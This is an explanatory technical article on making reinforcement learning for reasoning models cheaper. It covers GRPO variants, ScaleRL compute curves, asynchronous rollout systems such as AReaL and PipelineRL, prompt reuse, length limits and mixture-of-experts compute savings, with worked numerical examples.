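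How often this happens depends on how hard the problem is. With 16 attempts, a model that succeeds half the time produces a uniform group about once in 33,000 problems. The share of uniform groups rises to 19 percent when the success rate is 90 or 10 percent, and to 85 percent when it is 99 or 1 percent. As training makes more problems easy, it wastes a growing share of its compute on them.

The simplest remedy is to leave uniform groups out of the update. In the invented example, generating attempts uses a quarter of the FLOP in each step and updating uses three quarters. If 40 of the 100 problems give uniform groups, leaving them out saves 30 percent of the FLOP. It saves a much smaller share of the time, because the chips have already generated the attempts. A developer who could predict which 40 problems would give uniform groups, and skip them, would save 40 percent of both FLOP and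 time.

Khatri and colleagues use a rough prediction of this kind. They record how often the model solves each training problem and permanently remove any problem it solves at least 90 percent of the time. The rule relies on An and colleagues' observation that a problem usually stays easy once it has become easy. On a model with 8 billion parameters, both this rule and leaving out uniform groups raised the final score. One drawback is that training will not detect if the model later forgets how to solve a removed problem.

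Developers can also replace useless groups. *Rewarding the Unlikely* collects attempts with a nonzero advantage in a buffer and updates the model only when the buffer is full. Each update then uses a full batch, but the developer has to generate more attempts to fill it. Refilling can also leave chips idle. In Khatri and colleagues' system, each set of chips had a fixed quota of problems, and sets that drew many useless problems would have kept the others waiting. When they tested methods that normally refill, they therefore started with a larger batch of 1,280 attempts and dropped the useless ones. This usually left more than 768, their ordinary batch size.

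### Repairs to GRPO

Several developers have modified GRPO to correct specific faults. Yu and colleagues (2025) designed DAPO partly to stop the model settling too early on a few ways of answering. With ε at 0.2, a token that reached its clipping limit every time would rise from a probability of 0.01 to only 0.06 in ten rounds of updates. DAPO raises the upper limit to 0.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.2. The same token would then reach 0.12, so rare but useful steps can become more likely faster. DAPO also refills batches in the way just described.

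DAPO's other main change is to weight every token in a group equally, regardless of how long its attempt is. GRPO averages over the tokens of each attempt before it averages over attempts, so a token in a long attempt counts for less. In the example above, each token in a wrong attempt of 2,000 tokens has a weight of −0.77/2,000. In a wrong attempt of 10,000 tokens, the weight is a fifth as large, so GRPO discourages long failures less per token than short ones. DAPO instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group.

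Liu and colleagues (2025) identified similar biases in GRPO and proposed Dr. GRPO, which aims to get more from each token. It drops GRPO's division by each attempt's length and by the standard deviation. For example, a model might solve one problem in one of eight attempts and another in four of eight. With division by the standard deviation, the first problem gets 66 percent as much total weight in the update as the second, compared with 44 percent without it. GRPO therefore gives extra weight to very hard and very easy problems, where a single attempt decides the direction of the update.

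GSPO, from Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba (2025), computes and clips one ratio for each attempt, to match the reward, which also applies to the whole attempt. GRPO computes and clips a separate ratio for every token, so small shifts in individual token probabilities can drop some tokens of an attempt from the update and keep others. With GSPO, all the tokens in an attempt stay in or drop out together.

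In GRPO, a token in a correct attempt stops contributing to the update once its ratio passes the upper clipping limit. DeepSeek observed that a low limit can exclude a significant number of tokens and make the model worse, while a high one can make training unstable. It set ε to 10 for R1's first reinforcement learning stage, compared with the more common 0.2. CISPO, from the Chinese company MiniMax, caps the weight the ratio can give a token but always keeps the token in the update. If a token in a correct attempt has a ratio of 1.5, GRPO with ε at 0.2 would ignore it, while CISPO with a cap of 4 would multiply the token's advantage by 1.5 and train on it.

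Khatri and colleagues tested these repairs on the same 8-billion-parameter model. GSPO and CISPO reached much higher final scores than DAPO. DAPO's final score depended heavily on the upper clipping limit, whereas changing CISPO's cap from 4 to 5 or 8 made no significant difference. GSPO was less reliable, since several runs collapsed partway through. Restarting from a saved version fixed this for the 8-billion-parameter model but not for a larger one. Dividing by the group's standard deviation, by the whole batch's, or by neither gave similar results, so Dr. GRPO's removal of this division seems to matter little in practice.

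### A curve for reinforcement learning compute

These tests were part of a project that used more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. Khatri and colleagues, working largely at Meta, wanted to know whether they could predict the result of a long training run from a short one. They trained mostly on about 52,000 mathematics problems and held back another 1,000 for testing. Every 100 steps, the model made 16 attempts at each of the 1,000, and its pass rate was the share of attempts that were correct. A typical run used 80 chips, 64 to generate attempts and 16 to update the model.

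The pass rate R after C GPU-hours follows an S-shaped curve, known as a sigmoid, when plotted against the logarithm of compute:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate. A is the ceiling, the pass rate that training approaches as compute grows with the model and training problems held fixed. C_mid is the midpoint, the number of GPU-hours at which the model has made half of its eventual gain. The exponent B sets how steeply the curve rises around the midpoint.

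Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices from their tests into a recipe called ScaleRL. It uses CISPO, leaves out uniform groups, removes easy problems, and cuts off overlong reasoning by inserting an instruction to answer. Its fitted values are A = 0.610, B = 1.92 and C_mid = 2,542. After 2,542 GPU-hours, C_mid/C is 1, so the model has made 1/(1 + 1), or half, of its gain. After twice as many GPU-hours, C_mid/C is 0.5 and 0.5 to the power 1.92 is 0.264, so the model has made 1/1.264, or 79 percent, of its gain. Another doubling brings it to 93 percent, and a further one to 98 percent.

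In the largest run, Khatri and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, with 2,048 attempts in each batch. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours, which gave a ceiling of 0.645, and the rest of the run followed the curve closely. They also trained Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, for 50,000 GPU-hours, and a curve fitted to the first 16,000 again predicted the later results.

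These forecasts are less impressive than the size of the runs suggests, because they were tested where the score was barely changing. According to the fitted curve, the 8-billion-parameter model had made 93 percent of its gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98 percent by 100,000. The choice of curve still mattered. A power law, which researchers usually fit to pre-training, put the ceiling at 1.0 when fitted to nearly the same data, which would mean that the model eventually solves every problem on every attempt.

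### Reaching the ceiling sooner or raising it

Raising B or lowering the curve's midpoint brings the model to the same ceiling with less compute, while raising A lets it reach scores that the old recipe would not reach with any amount of compute. Khatri and colleagues estimate the uncertainty in A at about 0.02, based on three repeated runs.

| ScaleRL run | Ceiling A | Exponent B | Midpoint (GPU-hours) |
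|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: batches of 768 attempts, about 14,000 tokens each | 0.610 | 1.92 | 2,542 |
| Batches of 512 | 0.605 | 1.77 | 2,818 |
| Batches of 2,048 | 0.645 | 1.70 | 10,909 |
| Attempts of up to 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 1.89 | 11,272 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 1.65 | 4,242 |

Larger batches and longer attempts both raise the ceiling, but they more than quadruple the midpoint. This is why a method that wins a small test can lose a large one. Suppose the model starts with a pass rate of 30 percent. Putting the values for two batch sizes into the formula gives these pass rates:

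| GPU-hours | Batches of 768 | Batches of 2,048 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 51.9% | 35.3% |
| 16,000 | 60.1% | 52.7% |
| 50,000 | 60.9% | 62.1% |
| 100,000 | 61.0% | 63.7% |

At 4,000 GPU-hours, the smaller batches are far ahead. The larger ones overtake them only at around 38,000, long after most research projects would have stopped. A developer who chose between them based on a short run, without fitting a curve, would make the wrong choice for a long one. For a developer who has only 16,000 GPU-hours, the smaller batches remain the better choice despite their lower ceiling.

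Instability can also reverse a ranking. Khatri and colleagues' starting recipe worked until about 3,500 GPU-hours and then deteriorated, as more than a tenth of the attempts hit the length limit before finishing. Their version of DeepSeek's recipe became unstable after about 6,000. Neither problem would appear in a shorter test. (That version set ε to 0.2, so it may not show how DeepSeek's own settings would behave.)

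The most striking rise in the ceiling came from correcting a rounding mismatch. Developers generate attempts with one program and update the model with another. The programs round numbers differently, so the same model can give the same token slightly different probabilities in each. This distorts the ratio ρ, which should be exactly 1 when the parameters have not changed. MiniMax had traced most of the mismatch to the network's last layer and fixed it by computing that layer with 32-bit numbers. When Khatri and colleagues added this fix to a recipe with DAPO's objective, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

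In the finished ScaleRL recipe, however, the precision fix and most other components made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. Khatri and colleagues removed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours, and every version reached a ceiling within the margin of error. Even going back from CISPO to DAPO's objective barely changed the ceiling. Several components probably protect against the same kind of instability, so the recipe can do without any one of them as long as the others remain. The precision fix still helped Llama 4 Scout.

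Whether a choice raises the ceiling therefore depends on the rest of the recipe. The paper is not entirely consistent about this. Its abstract lists problem selection among the choices that mainly affect efficiency, but removing easy problems raised the ceiling in its test. It also classes the method for overlapping generation and updating as an efficiency choice, but attributes a higher ceiling to that method in an appendix. The evidence is firmer for batch size, attempt length and model size, which raised the ceiling within the full recipe by more than the margin of error.

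The efficiency gains from individual components were modest. The exponent was 2.01 with CISPO and 1.77 with DAPO's objective. If both had the same midpoint, DAPO would need 16 percent more GPU-hours to achieve 90 percent of the gain. Model size had a much larger effect. Llama 4 Scout outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, though this excludes the compute used to pre-train Scout.

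All of these ceilings apply to pass rates on problems similar to those used in training. With small batches, scores on other benchmarks stopped improving early, even while the pass rate on the held-back problems kept rising.

### A straight line instead of a curve

Other researchers fit a simpler law, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points:

R(C) = R₀ + k × ln(C/C_ref)

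Here k sets the slope, and C_ref is the compute at which the line passes through the starting score. In April 2026, Meta reported gains of this kind in the training scores of its Muse Spark model. The law has no maximum score, so it cannot hold forever, but many runs end before scores visibly level off.

The two laws are hard to tell apart over a short range of compute. On the ScaleRL curve, the model has made 21 percent of its possible gain at half the midpoint compute, 50 percent at the midpoint and 79 percent at twice the midpoint. These points lie on a straight line that rises 29 percentage points with each doubling of compute. After the next doubling, the line would reach 108 percent, while the curve reaches 93 percent.

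Cheng and colleagues tested both laws on two of their Qwen3-14B runs, one trained on mathematics and the other on mathematics and code. They fitted the laws to the first 200 steps and then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line. The run that included code began to level off, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. For that run, the sigmoid gave better predictions for MATH-500, AIME, a planning benchmark called ACPBench, and the average of all the benchmarks.

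The forecasts for mathematics and for the average score held up well to about twice the compute. Those for programming and planning, where scores fluctuated more during training, were less reliable. This test was harder than Khatri and colleagues' in one respect, because it used separate benchmarks, some from fields outside the training problems. But one doubling is a short range for a forecast. On AIME 2024, the fitted slopes correspond to gains of 3.9 points per doubling of compute for the mathematics run and 6.6 for the run with code, and the experiment doesn't show how long either rate would last.

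Cheng and colleagues also derived both laws from their simplified model of shifting strategies. Each law was a good approximation over a limited range of compute, so a close fit over such a range is weak evidence for where the ceiling is.

Their own fits show how uncertain an estimated ceiling can be. For the mathematics run, the fitted ceiling on MATH-500 was 100 percent because the fitting procedure allowed nothing higher. For the run with code, the fitted ceiling on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, was 48.5 percent when they measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0 percent when they measured it in training steps, even though the model and its scores were the same.

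## Making long attempts cheaper to generate

Most of the GPU-hours in reinforcement learning go into generating attempts, and chips do this efficiently only when many attempts share each fetch of the parameters from memory. *PipelineRL* (Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2025) reports that on a single Nvidia H100 running a model with 7 billion parameters, output rose almost in proportion to the number of simultaneous attempts, up to 128.

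### Waiting for the longest attempt

In synchronous training, the developer generates a batch of attempts, updates the model on it, and only then starts the next batch. Attempts vary greatly in length, so most finish long before the last one.

Suppose a chip generates eight attempts at once, each at 100 tokens per second. Their lengths are 2,000, 4,000, 4,000, 6,000, 6,000, 8,000, 10,000 and 24,000 tokens. Seven finish within 100 seconds, but the last takes 240. The chip could have produced 8 × 24,000 = 192,000 tokens in that time, but it produced 64,000, a third of its capacity. If a new attempt had started whenever one finished, the chip would have needed 80 seconds to produce 64,000 tokens.

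Adding chips doesn't solve the problem, because each chip then has fewer attempts to work on but the longest attempt takes just as long. *RL Systems Mind the Gap* (Chen, Cheang and Patel, 2026) reports one run in which a single slow attempt took 7,500 seconds, or more than two hours.

### Generating while the model is being updated

Asynchronous training removes the wait by letting one group of chips (the generators) write attempts while another (the trainer) updates the model. Fu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *AReaL*, describe a system of this kind from Tsinghua University and Ant Group. It works as follows:

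1. The generators start a new attempt whenever one finishes.
2. A separate program scores each finished attempt and puts it in a buffer.
3. When the buffer holds a full batch, the trainer takes the oldest attempts, updates the model on them and discards them.
4. The generators interrupt their unfinished attempts, load the new parameters and continue from where they stopped.

A long attempt may therefore begin under version 10 of the model and end under version 14. By the time the trainer uses it, the model may have changed again. Staleness is the gap between the version that generated an attempt and the version being trained on it.

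AReaL limits staleness by holding back new attempts. If B is the batch size, i the current version and η the largest permitted gap, the total number of attempts started, N, must satisfy:

⌊(N − 1)/B⌋ ≤ i + η

The brackets mean rounding down. With batches of 512, version 10 and η = 4, the generators can have started at most 7,680 attempts. The trainer has already used 5,120 of them, which leaves at most 2,560, or five batches, in progress or waiting. With η = 0, only the next batch can be in progress, so training is synchronous again.

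Stale attempts also upset the clipping in PPO and GRPO. Suppose a token in a correct attempt had a probability of 0.30 when the model wrote it, and later updates have already raised this to 0.40. The ratio is 1.33, above the usual limit of 1.2, so the token adds nothing to the update. Fu and colleagues use a correction with two separate ratios:

w × min[ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A]

Here ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability just before this update, 0.40, so clipping now allows movement between 0.32 and 0.48. The weight w is 0.40/0.30, or 1.33, which compensates for the older model choosing this token less often than the newer one would.

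In tests on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the correction raised the AIME 2024 score from 23.3 to 42.2 percent when attempts were up to four steps old. Synchronous training scored 42.0 percent. With no limit on the age of attempts, the score was 36.9 percent even with the correction. Removing the limit also added little speed. Fu and colleagues measured 129,000 tokens per second in synchronous training, 357,000 with a limit of two steps, and 397,000 with no limit.

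### AReaL's 2.77 and PipelineRL's factor of two

The best-known figure for AReaL, a speed-up of 2.77 times, comes from the smallest model and compares AReaL with a synchronous version of itself. Fu and colleagues also estimated how long training would take with verl, a widely used open-source program that was faster than their synchronous version. All the runs used Nvidia H800 chips.

| Model and task | GPUs | AReaL (hours) | Synchronous AReaL (hours) | verl (hours) |
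|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, mathematics | 128 | 14.8 | 41.0 (2.77×) | 33.6 (2.27×) |
| 7 billion, mathematics | 192 | 25.4 | 57.7 (2.27×) | 52.1 (2.05×) |
| 14 billion, programming | 256 | 21.9 | 48.8 (2.23×) | 44.4 (2.03×) |
| 32 billion, programming | 384 | 31.1 | 51.1 (1.64×) | 46.4 (1.49×) |

The gain over verl on the largest model was about 1.5 times. Final scores were close to those of synchronous training in every comparison.

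PipelineRL, which Piché and colleagues developed mainly at the software company ServiceNow, also changes the parameters in the middle of an attempt. AReaL then discards the cache (the intermediate results a model stores for every token it has processed) and recomputes it with the new parameters. PipelineRL keeps the old cache, so the interruption is very short and the generators can receive new parameters after every update. In a separate test, Piché and colleagues found that the outdated cache moved the model's output only slightly further from that of the newest version.

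Within each attempt, the early tokens come from older versions of the model than the late ones. To correct for this, PipelineRL weights the update by the ratio of new to old probability, capped at 5. Some tokens were more than 50,000 attempts, or about 50 updates, out of date. Even so, a statistical measure of how useful old samples still are was about the same as in conventional training with eight updates per round of generation.

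Piché and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 17,000 mathematics problems using 128 H100 chips. The model reached the same reward about twice as fast as with conventional training at 32 updates per round, the most that remained stable. The factor of two is partly an estimate, because they measured conventional generation on 16 chips and updating on another 16, then adjusted the result to represent 128 instead of running it at full scale. They expect a smaller gain with very few chips, because each has plenty of attempts to generate, and with very many, because the time needed to generate one long attempt limits the speed.

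Tolerating staleness also lets the generators be far from the trainer. *Laminar* (2025), a paper on another asynchronous system, cites INTELLECT-2, a reasoning model trained by globally decentralised reinforcement learning. Generation suits this arrangement because the machines exchange little data. A model with 10 billion parameters takes up 20 gigabytes, which can be sent over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in under three minutes. The attempts sent back are text, about 40 kilobytes per 10,000 tokens. Spreading the work does not reduce the arithmetic, but it lets a developer use chips that are not all in one data centre.

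### Balancing the generators and the trainer

An asynchronous system still leaves chips idle if generation and training run at different speeds. Chen and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis trained several large models on software tasks and found that the trainer was idle between 30 and 74 percent of the time.

In the run with the shortest wait, 192 H200s generated attempts for a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 64 updated it. The trainer could process 2.75 attempts per second, but the generators delivered only 1.95. The training chips therefore waited 30 percent of the time, which wasted under 8 percent of all chip time because they made up only a quarter of the chips. Generation was more wasteful. To avoid waiting for slow attempts, Chen and colleagues started more than they needed and dropped the unfinished ones once they had a full batch, throwing away 60 percent of those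 they started. This also favours short attempts, which are more likely to finish in time.

The 74 percent wait came from a run on GLM-5, another large open-weight model, with 128 H200s for training and 128 for generation. The wait wasted 37 percent of all chip time. The trainer could process attempts five times as fast as the generators delivered usable ones. If generation sped up in proportion to the number of chips, moving 85 chips from the trainer to the generators would balance the two and raise output by two thirds. That may be impossible, since the trainer needs enough chips to hold the model in memory. The shortage of usable attempts was also partly due to easy problems. The model solved 55 percent of the problems in all 16 attempts, and those attempts contributed nothing to the update. Harder problems would have produced more usable attempts from the same chips.

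Another option is to save unfinished attempts and resume them in a later batch. For software tasks, this means keeping each sandbox open with its half-edited files. The updated model then has to continue from edits it might not make itself. In the run where Chen and colleagues tried this, the trainer still waited 60 percent of the time, and they suspect that continuing from such edits contributed to the run's low success rate.

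MiniMax has described a much larger system. Its *Forge* (February 2026) separates the program that carries out a task from the software that trains the model, so that developers can train different kinds of agent on the same system. *Forge V2.0* (December 2026) describes reinforcement learning on a cluster of 10,000 accelerators, with about 3 trillion parameters and texts of up to a million tokens. MiniMax used it to train M4, which the company lists at 2.74 trillion parameters, with 66 billion active for each token. These are MiniMax's own figures, and they show the size of the system, not how much compute it saves. A large cluster can have as much idle time as a small one, so measuring the saving would require a comparison with another system training the same model.

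### Reusing the prompt

GRPO generates many answers to each problem, and a simple system processes the same prompt again for every one. Suppose a prompt contains 8,000 tokens and the model writes 16 answers of 500 tokens each. Processing the prompt again with each answer takes 16 × 8,500 = 136,000 tokens. Processing it once takes 8,000 + 16 × 500 = 16,000 tokens, a reduction of 88 percent. If the prompt is a 200-token mathematics problem and each answer is 10,000 tokens long, the reduction is under 2 percent.

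Arctic RL, from the data company Snowflake, removes this repetition in both generation and updating. Joseph writes in *Accelerate Reinforcement Learning with Snowflake Arctic RL Unified Backend*, a guide on the company's website, that duplicates make up 80 to 95 percent of tokens when prompts are thousands of tokens long. Prompts are often that long in Snowflake's main example, writing database queries, because they have to describe the database.

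According to Snowflake, updates ran up to six times as fast, and a full training run on 32 H200s finished 3.5 times as fast as with verl, in about 36 hours instead of five days. On a public set of database questions, with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the speed-up over verl was only 1.4 times. These are all Snowflake's own measurements, and they are weak evidence of the speed-up for mathematical reasoning models, whose prompts are short and whose attempts are long.

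### Smaller numbers and cheaper attention

Since generation spends so much time fetching parameters, storing them in fewer bits makes it faster. Going from 16 bits to 8 would double the speed if fetching were the only limit. Chen and colleagues say it is common to generate attempts with 8-bit numbers and update the model with 16-bit ones, and they did this in three of their four runs. They did not repeat those runs with 16-bit generation, so the actual speedup is unknown. But lower precision can worsen the rounding mismatch between generator and trainer, which lowered the ceiling in Khatri and colleagues' tests. The probability ratios that correct for staleness can also partly correct for this mismatch.

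The cache also limits how many long attempts a chip can generate at once. Suppose a chip has 60 gigabytes free for the cache and each token needs 100 kilobytes. The chip can then hold 600,000 tokens, or 60 attempts of 10,000 tokens each. If each token needed only a quarter as much memory, the chip could hold 240 attempts, and all of them would share each fetch of the parameters. The model also has to read the cache for every new token, which takes longer as the attempt grows.

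Developers have tried two main ways to reduce the computation that attention requires. One is "lightning attention", used in MiniMax-M1, which compresses the earlier text into a running summary of fixed size, so the work per token does not grow with the length of the text. The summary can lose details that matter later, so M1 kept ordinary attention in some layers. MiniMax went back to ordinary attention in every layer for its next model, M2.

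The other way is sparse attention, in which a preliminary step that takes little compute picks out the earlier tokens that matter most, and the model attends only to those. DeepSeek's version selects individual tokens. If it picks 2,000 out of 32,000, the main attention step reads only a sixteenth of the cache, although the preliminary step still has to score all 32,000. MiniMax adopted sparse attention for M3, selecting blocks of text instead of single tokens. NVIDIA's *Deploy Long-Context Reasoning and Agentic Workflows with MiniMax M3* reports that, with a million tokens of text, M3 uses a twentieth of M2's computation per token and generates text 15 times faster. For M4, according to Mediasat's *MiniMax Unveils M4 AI Model Built for Huawei Chips, Not Nvidia* (2026), MiniMax claims a cache a quarter as large and eight times the generation throughput of its previous mechanism.

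These are vendors' figures for running finished models. The same mechanisms should speed up generation during training, but by less when attempts are short. Attention accounts for nearly all of the computation at a million tokens, but the rest of the network accounts for a much larger share at 10,000.

### Limiting the length of attempts

The most direct way to save compute is to stop long attempts early. In the example of eight attempts, a limit of 10,000 tokens would cut the batch time from 240 seconds to 100 while shortening only one attempt. But a model may need those extra tokens on the hardest problems. An attempt cut off by the limit earns no reward even if it was heading for the right answer, so training also discourages long reasoning. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, a higher limit raised the performance ceiling but more than quadrupled the compute needed to get halfway to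 it.

Developers can soften the limit on length. Piché and colleagues subtract a small penalty as an attempt approaches the maximum length, and ScaleRL inserts an instruction to answer. A reward can also depend on the time taken. MiniMax argues in its first account of Forge that rewarding only correct results produces correct but slow agents, which might, for example, use tools one after another when they could use several at once. *The Impossible Triangle* (2026), a personal blog post, credits such a reward with making M2.5 complete tasks 37 percent faster than earlier versions, but this figure is second-hand and measures the finished model's speed, not the training time saved.

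### Why reported speed-ups rarely multiply

AReaL's 2.77-fold speedup and Arctic RL's 3.5-fold speedup can't be multiplied to predict a system almost ten times as fast. Both systems overlap generation with updating, so both figures include the gain from removing the same idle time. The figures also come from different models, tasks and chips.

The eight attempts show how large the error can be. The original batch takes 240 seconds:

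| Change | Time for eight attempts | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Start a new attempt whenever one finishes | 80 seconds | 3.0× |
| Limit attempts to 10,000 tokens | 100 seconds | 2.4× |
| Both, if the factors multiplied | 33 seconds | 7.2× |
| Both, in fact | 62.5 seconds | 3.84× |

Most of the benefit of the length limit came from no longer waiting for the longest attempt. Filling empty places with new attempts already removes that wait, so adding the limit saves only the 14,000 tokens it cuts off. The total falls from 64,000 tokens to 50,000, a factor of 1.28. Because this factor is measured with the first change already in place, it can be multiplied by the first change's factor of 3.0, giving a combined factor of 3.84.

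Speeding up one stage also has a smaller effect on the whole run than on that stage. If updating takes a fifth of the time in a synchronous system, making it six times as fast shortens the run by 17 percent. In an asynchronous system, the slower of generation and updating limits the speed of the run. The trainer in the GLM-5 run was already idle for 74 percent of the time, so a faster update would have saved almost no time unless it freed chips for generation.

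Developers can avoid double counting by changing one component of a complete system at a time. Fu and colleagues tested the interruption of unfinished attempts in AReaL this way. Interrupting them raised generation throughput on 32 GPUs by 12 percent for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 17 percent for the 7-billion-parameter model.

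## Sparse expert routing

A mixture of experts (MoE) is a network that uses only some of its parameters for each token, which saves compute in both pre-training and reinforcement learning.

Each layer of a language model has an attention step followed by a feed-forward network that processes each token separately. In a dense model, each layer sends every token through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer has many of these networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. The idea dates from 1991, and *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (2017) applied it to language models with up to 137 billion parameters.

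### One token through one layer

Trinity Large is an open-weight MoE model from the US company Arcee AI. Each of its MoE layers has 256 experts, of which the router picks four, and one shared expert that processes every token. Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues (2026), in *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, describe the layer with three equations:

- score of expert i: sᵢ = σ(u · eᵢ)
- weight of a chosen expert: gᵢ = sᵢ / (sum of the chosen experts' scores)
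- output of the layer: u + F_shared(u) + Σ gᵢFᵢ(u)

Here u is the list of 3,072 numbers that represents the token at this point in the network, and eᵢ is a list of the same length that the router has learned for expert i. The router multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and the function σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. F is the calculation an expert performs.

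For example, a smaller layer might have six experts, of which the router picks two. If the token is "primes" in the earlier problem about the primes below 20, and its scores are 0.80, 0.10, 0.40, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.05, the router picks experts 1 and 3. Their weights are 0.80/1.20 = 0.67 and 0.40/1.20 = 0.33. The layer adds two thirds of expert 1's output, one third of expert 3's output and the shared expert's full output to u, then passes the sum to the next layer, which has its own router and experts. The layer does not run the other four experts for this token.

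Nobody assigns the experts subjects such as law or chemistry, though their name suggests it. The router learns its lists of numbers along with the rest of the network, from errors in predicting the next token. It chooses experts again for every token in every layer, so neighbouring words in a sentence can go to different experts. Sirovatka and colleagues also add a small penalty for using the experts unevenly within a single text, which pushes the tokens of an algebra textbook, for example, to spread over all 256. An expert may still come to handle certain kinds of token more than others, but nothing in the design makes it specialize in a subject.

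### Trinity Large's parameters

An MoE model's total parameters include every parameter it stores, but only the active parameters are used for a given token. Trinity's published dimensions are enough to calculate both counts. Each expert has three 3,072 × 3,072 matrices, or 28.3 million parameters in total. Of the 60 layers, 54 have experts and six have an ordinary feed-forward network.

| Part of the network | Total (billions) | Active (billions) |
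|---|---|---|
| Experts: 54 layers × 257 stored, 5 used | 392.9 | 7.6 |
| Attention in 60 layers | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Six ordinary feed-forward networks | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Conversion of tokens to numbers and back | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Sum | 398.6 | 13.3 |

These sums match Arcee's figures of 400 billion total and 13 billion active parameters. The router selects 4 of 256 experts, or 1.6 percent, but 3.3 percent of the parameters are active because attention and the shared expert run for every token.

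Arcee trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens, with 13 billion of its 400 billion parameters active for each token. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, training took 6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion = 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If all 400 billion parameters had been active, training would have taken 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 31 times as much.

### Which dense model to compare it with

The factor of 31 overstates the saving. A dense model with 400 billion parameters, trained on the same text, should outperform Trinity, so a developer who wanted only Trinity's quality would train a smaller one. A dense model with 13 billion parameters would be too weak. The fair comparison is with a dense model that performs as well as Trinity, whose size has to be found by experiment.

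Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran such experiments at Ant Group in *Towards Greater Leverage*. They define the saving as the compute a dense model needs to reach a given loss (its average prediction error), divided by the compute an MoE model needs for the same loss. After training more than 300 models, they tested their conclusions on a larger pair. The MoE model had 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion were active, and the dense model had 6.1 billion. Both were trained on the same trillion tokens.

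The final losses of the MoE and dense models differed by about 0.01. The MoE model stored 21 times as many parameters as it used, but the saving was only about sevenfold (6.1/0.85). Despite their similar losses, the models had different strengths. The MoE model's average benchmark score was slightly higher, 45.5 against 44.0, and it led by 16 points on one programming test. But it scored only 35.7 on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, where the dense model scored 48.0. A developer of reasoning models would want to know whether that gap persists in larger models.

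Tian and colleagues also fitted a formula for the saving:

saving = (A + 0.0163)^(−p), where p = 0.0761 log₁₀C − 1.23 + 0.117 log₂G − 0.0167(log₂G)²

A is the share of experts that run for a token, and C is the training compute in FLOP. G measures how finely the layer is divided into experts and equals twice the length of u divided by the internal width of an expert. The paper does not give the bases of its logarithms, but the two used here reproduce its results. With 3.1 percent of the experts running, G = 12 and 10²² FLOP, p is 0.65 and the saving is 7.2.

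For Trinity, A is 5/257, G is 2 and C is 1.3 × 10²⁴, which gives a saving of about 10. By this formula, a dense model would need about 140 billion parameters to match Trinity. The estimate is rough, because Tian and colleagues fitted the formula to runs of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and Trinity's run was more than 4,000 times larger. Still, the estimated saving is a third of the saving one would infer from the ratio of total to active parameters.

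### Evidence from scaling studies and Snowball

Google's Switch Transformer provided early evidence for mixture-of-experts (MoE) models in 2021. It sent each token to a single expert and reached the quality of a dense model in much less training time, with the same arithmetic per token. A year later, Clark and colleagues compared models of many sizes, all trained on the same amount of text, and concluded that the MoE advantage shrinks as models grow.

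Tian and colleagues argue that this test put the MoE models at a disadvantage, because MoE models need more text. Each expert learns only from the tokens the router sends it. *Slicing and Dicing* (2026) found the same effect in tiny models. MoE models with 10 million active parameters did worse than dense ones after 200 million training tokens, the amount usually recommended for that size, but better after 4 billion. With 20 million active parameters, they did worse after 400 million tokens and better after 2 billion. The saving therefore depends on having plenty of text as well as on the design.

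How the saving changes with scale is less certain. In Tian and colleagues' formula, the saving for the same design grows from a factor of 4.6 at 10²⁰ FLOP to 7.2 at 10²² FLOP. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) points out that adding experts can change mainly the constant in the law that relates loss to compute and leave the exponent unchanged, in which case the saving would be the same factor at every scale. None of these studies includes a dense model trained with as much compute as Trinity, so they cannot settle the question for the largest runs.

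Marin, an open project that publishes its code and data, has compared two of its own models at a larger scale. Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, reports that the base version of its MoE model, Snowball, beats the earlier dense Marin 32B on the set of benchmarks that Marin published with the dense model. Snowball has 67 billion total parameters and 2 billion active ones, a sixteenth of the dense model's 32 billion. It used only about a tenth of the FLOP, however, because it trained on more text:

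- Snowball: 6 × 2 billion × 10 trillion = 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP
- Marin 32B: 6 × 32 billion × 6.4 trillion = 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The comparison does not isolate the effect of the experts, because Marin had more experience by the time it trained Snowball and the dense run had gone badly at times. Marin's retrospective describes unstable loss between steps 70,000 and 80,000. According to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025), one researcher kept the run going over the summer and had to switch architectures partway through. Some of the tenfold saving must come from better training in general, but the published comparison doesn't show how much.

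### Memory, communication and serving

These savings are all in FLOP. An MoE model also has to store the experts it isn't using. At one byte per parameter, Trinity takes up 400 gigabytes, so it needs at least three Nvidia H200 chips, which hold 141 gigabytes each. The formula estimates that a dense model with 140 billion parameters would match Trinity, and that model would take up 140 gigabytes. By this estimate, Trinity needs a tenth of the arithmetic but almost three times the memory. Snowball also stores twice as many parameters as the dense model it beats.

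MoE can still be the better choice when memory is fixed. According to Tian and colleagues, *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) found that an MoE model can outperform a dense one with the same total number of parameters. The MoE model does less arithmetic per token, so it can train on more text with the same compute.

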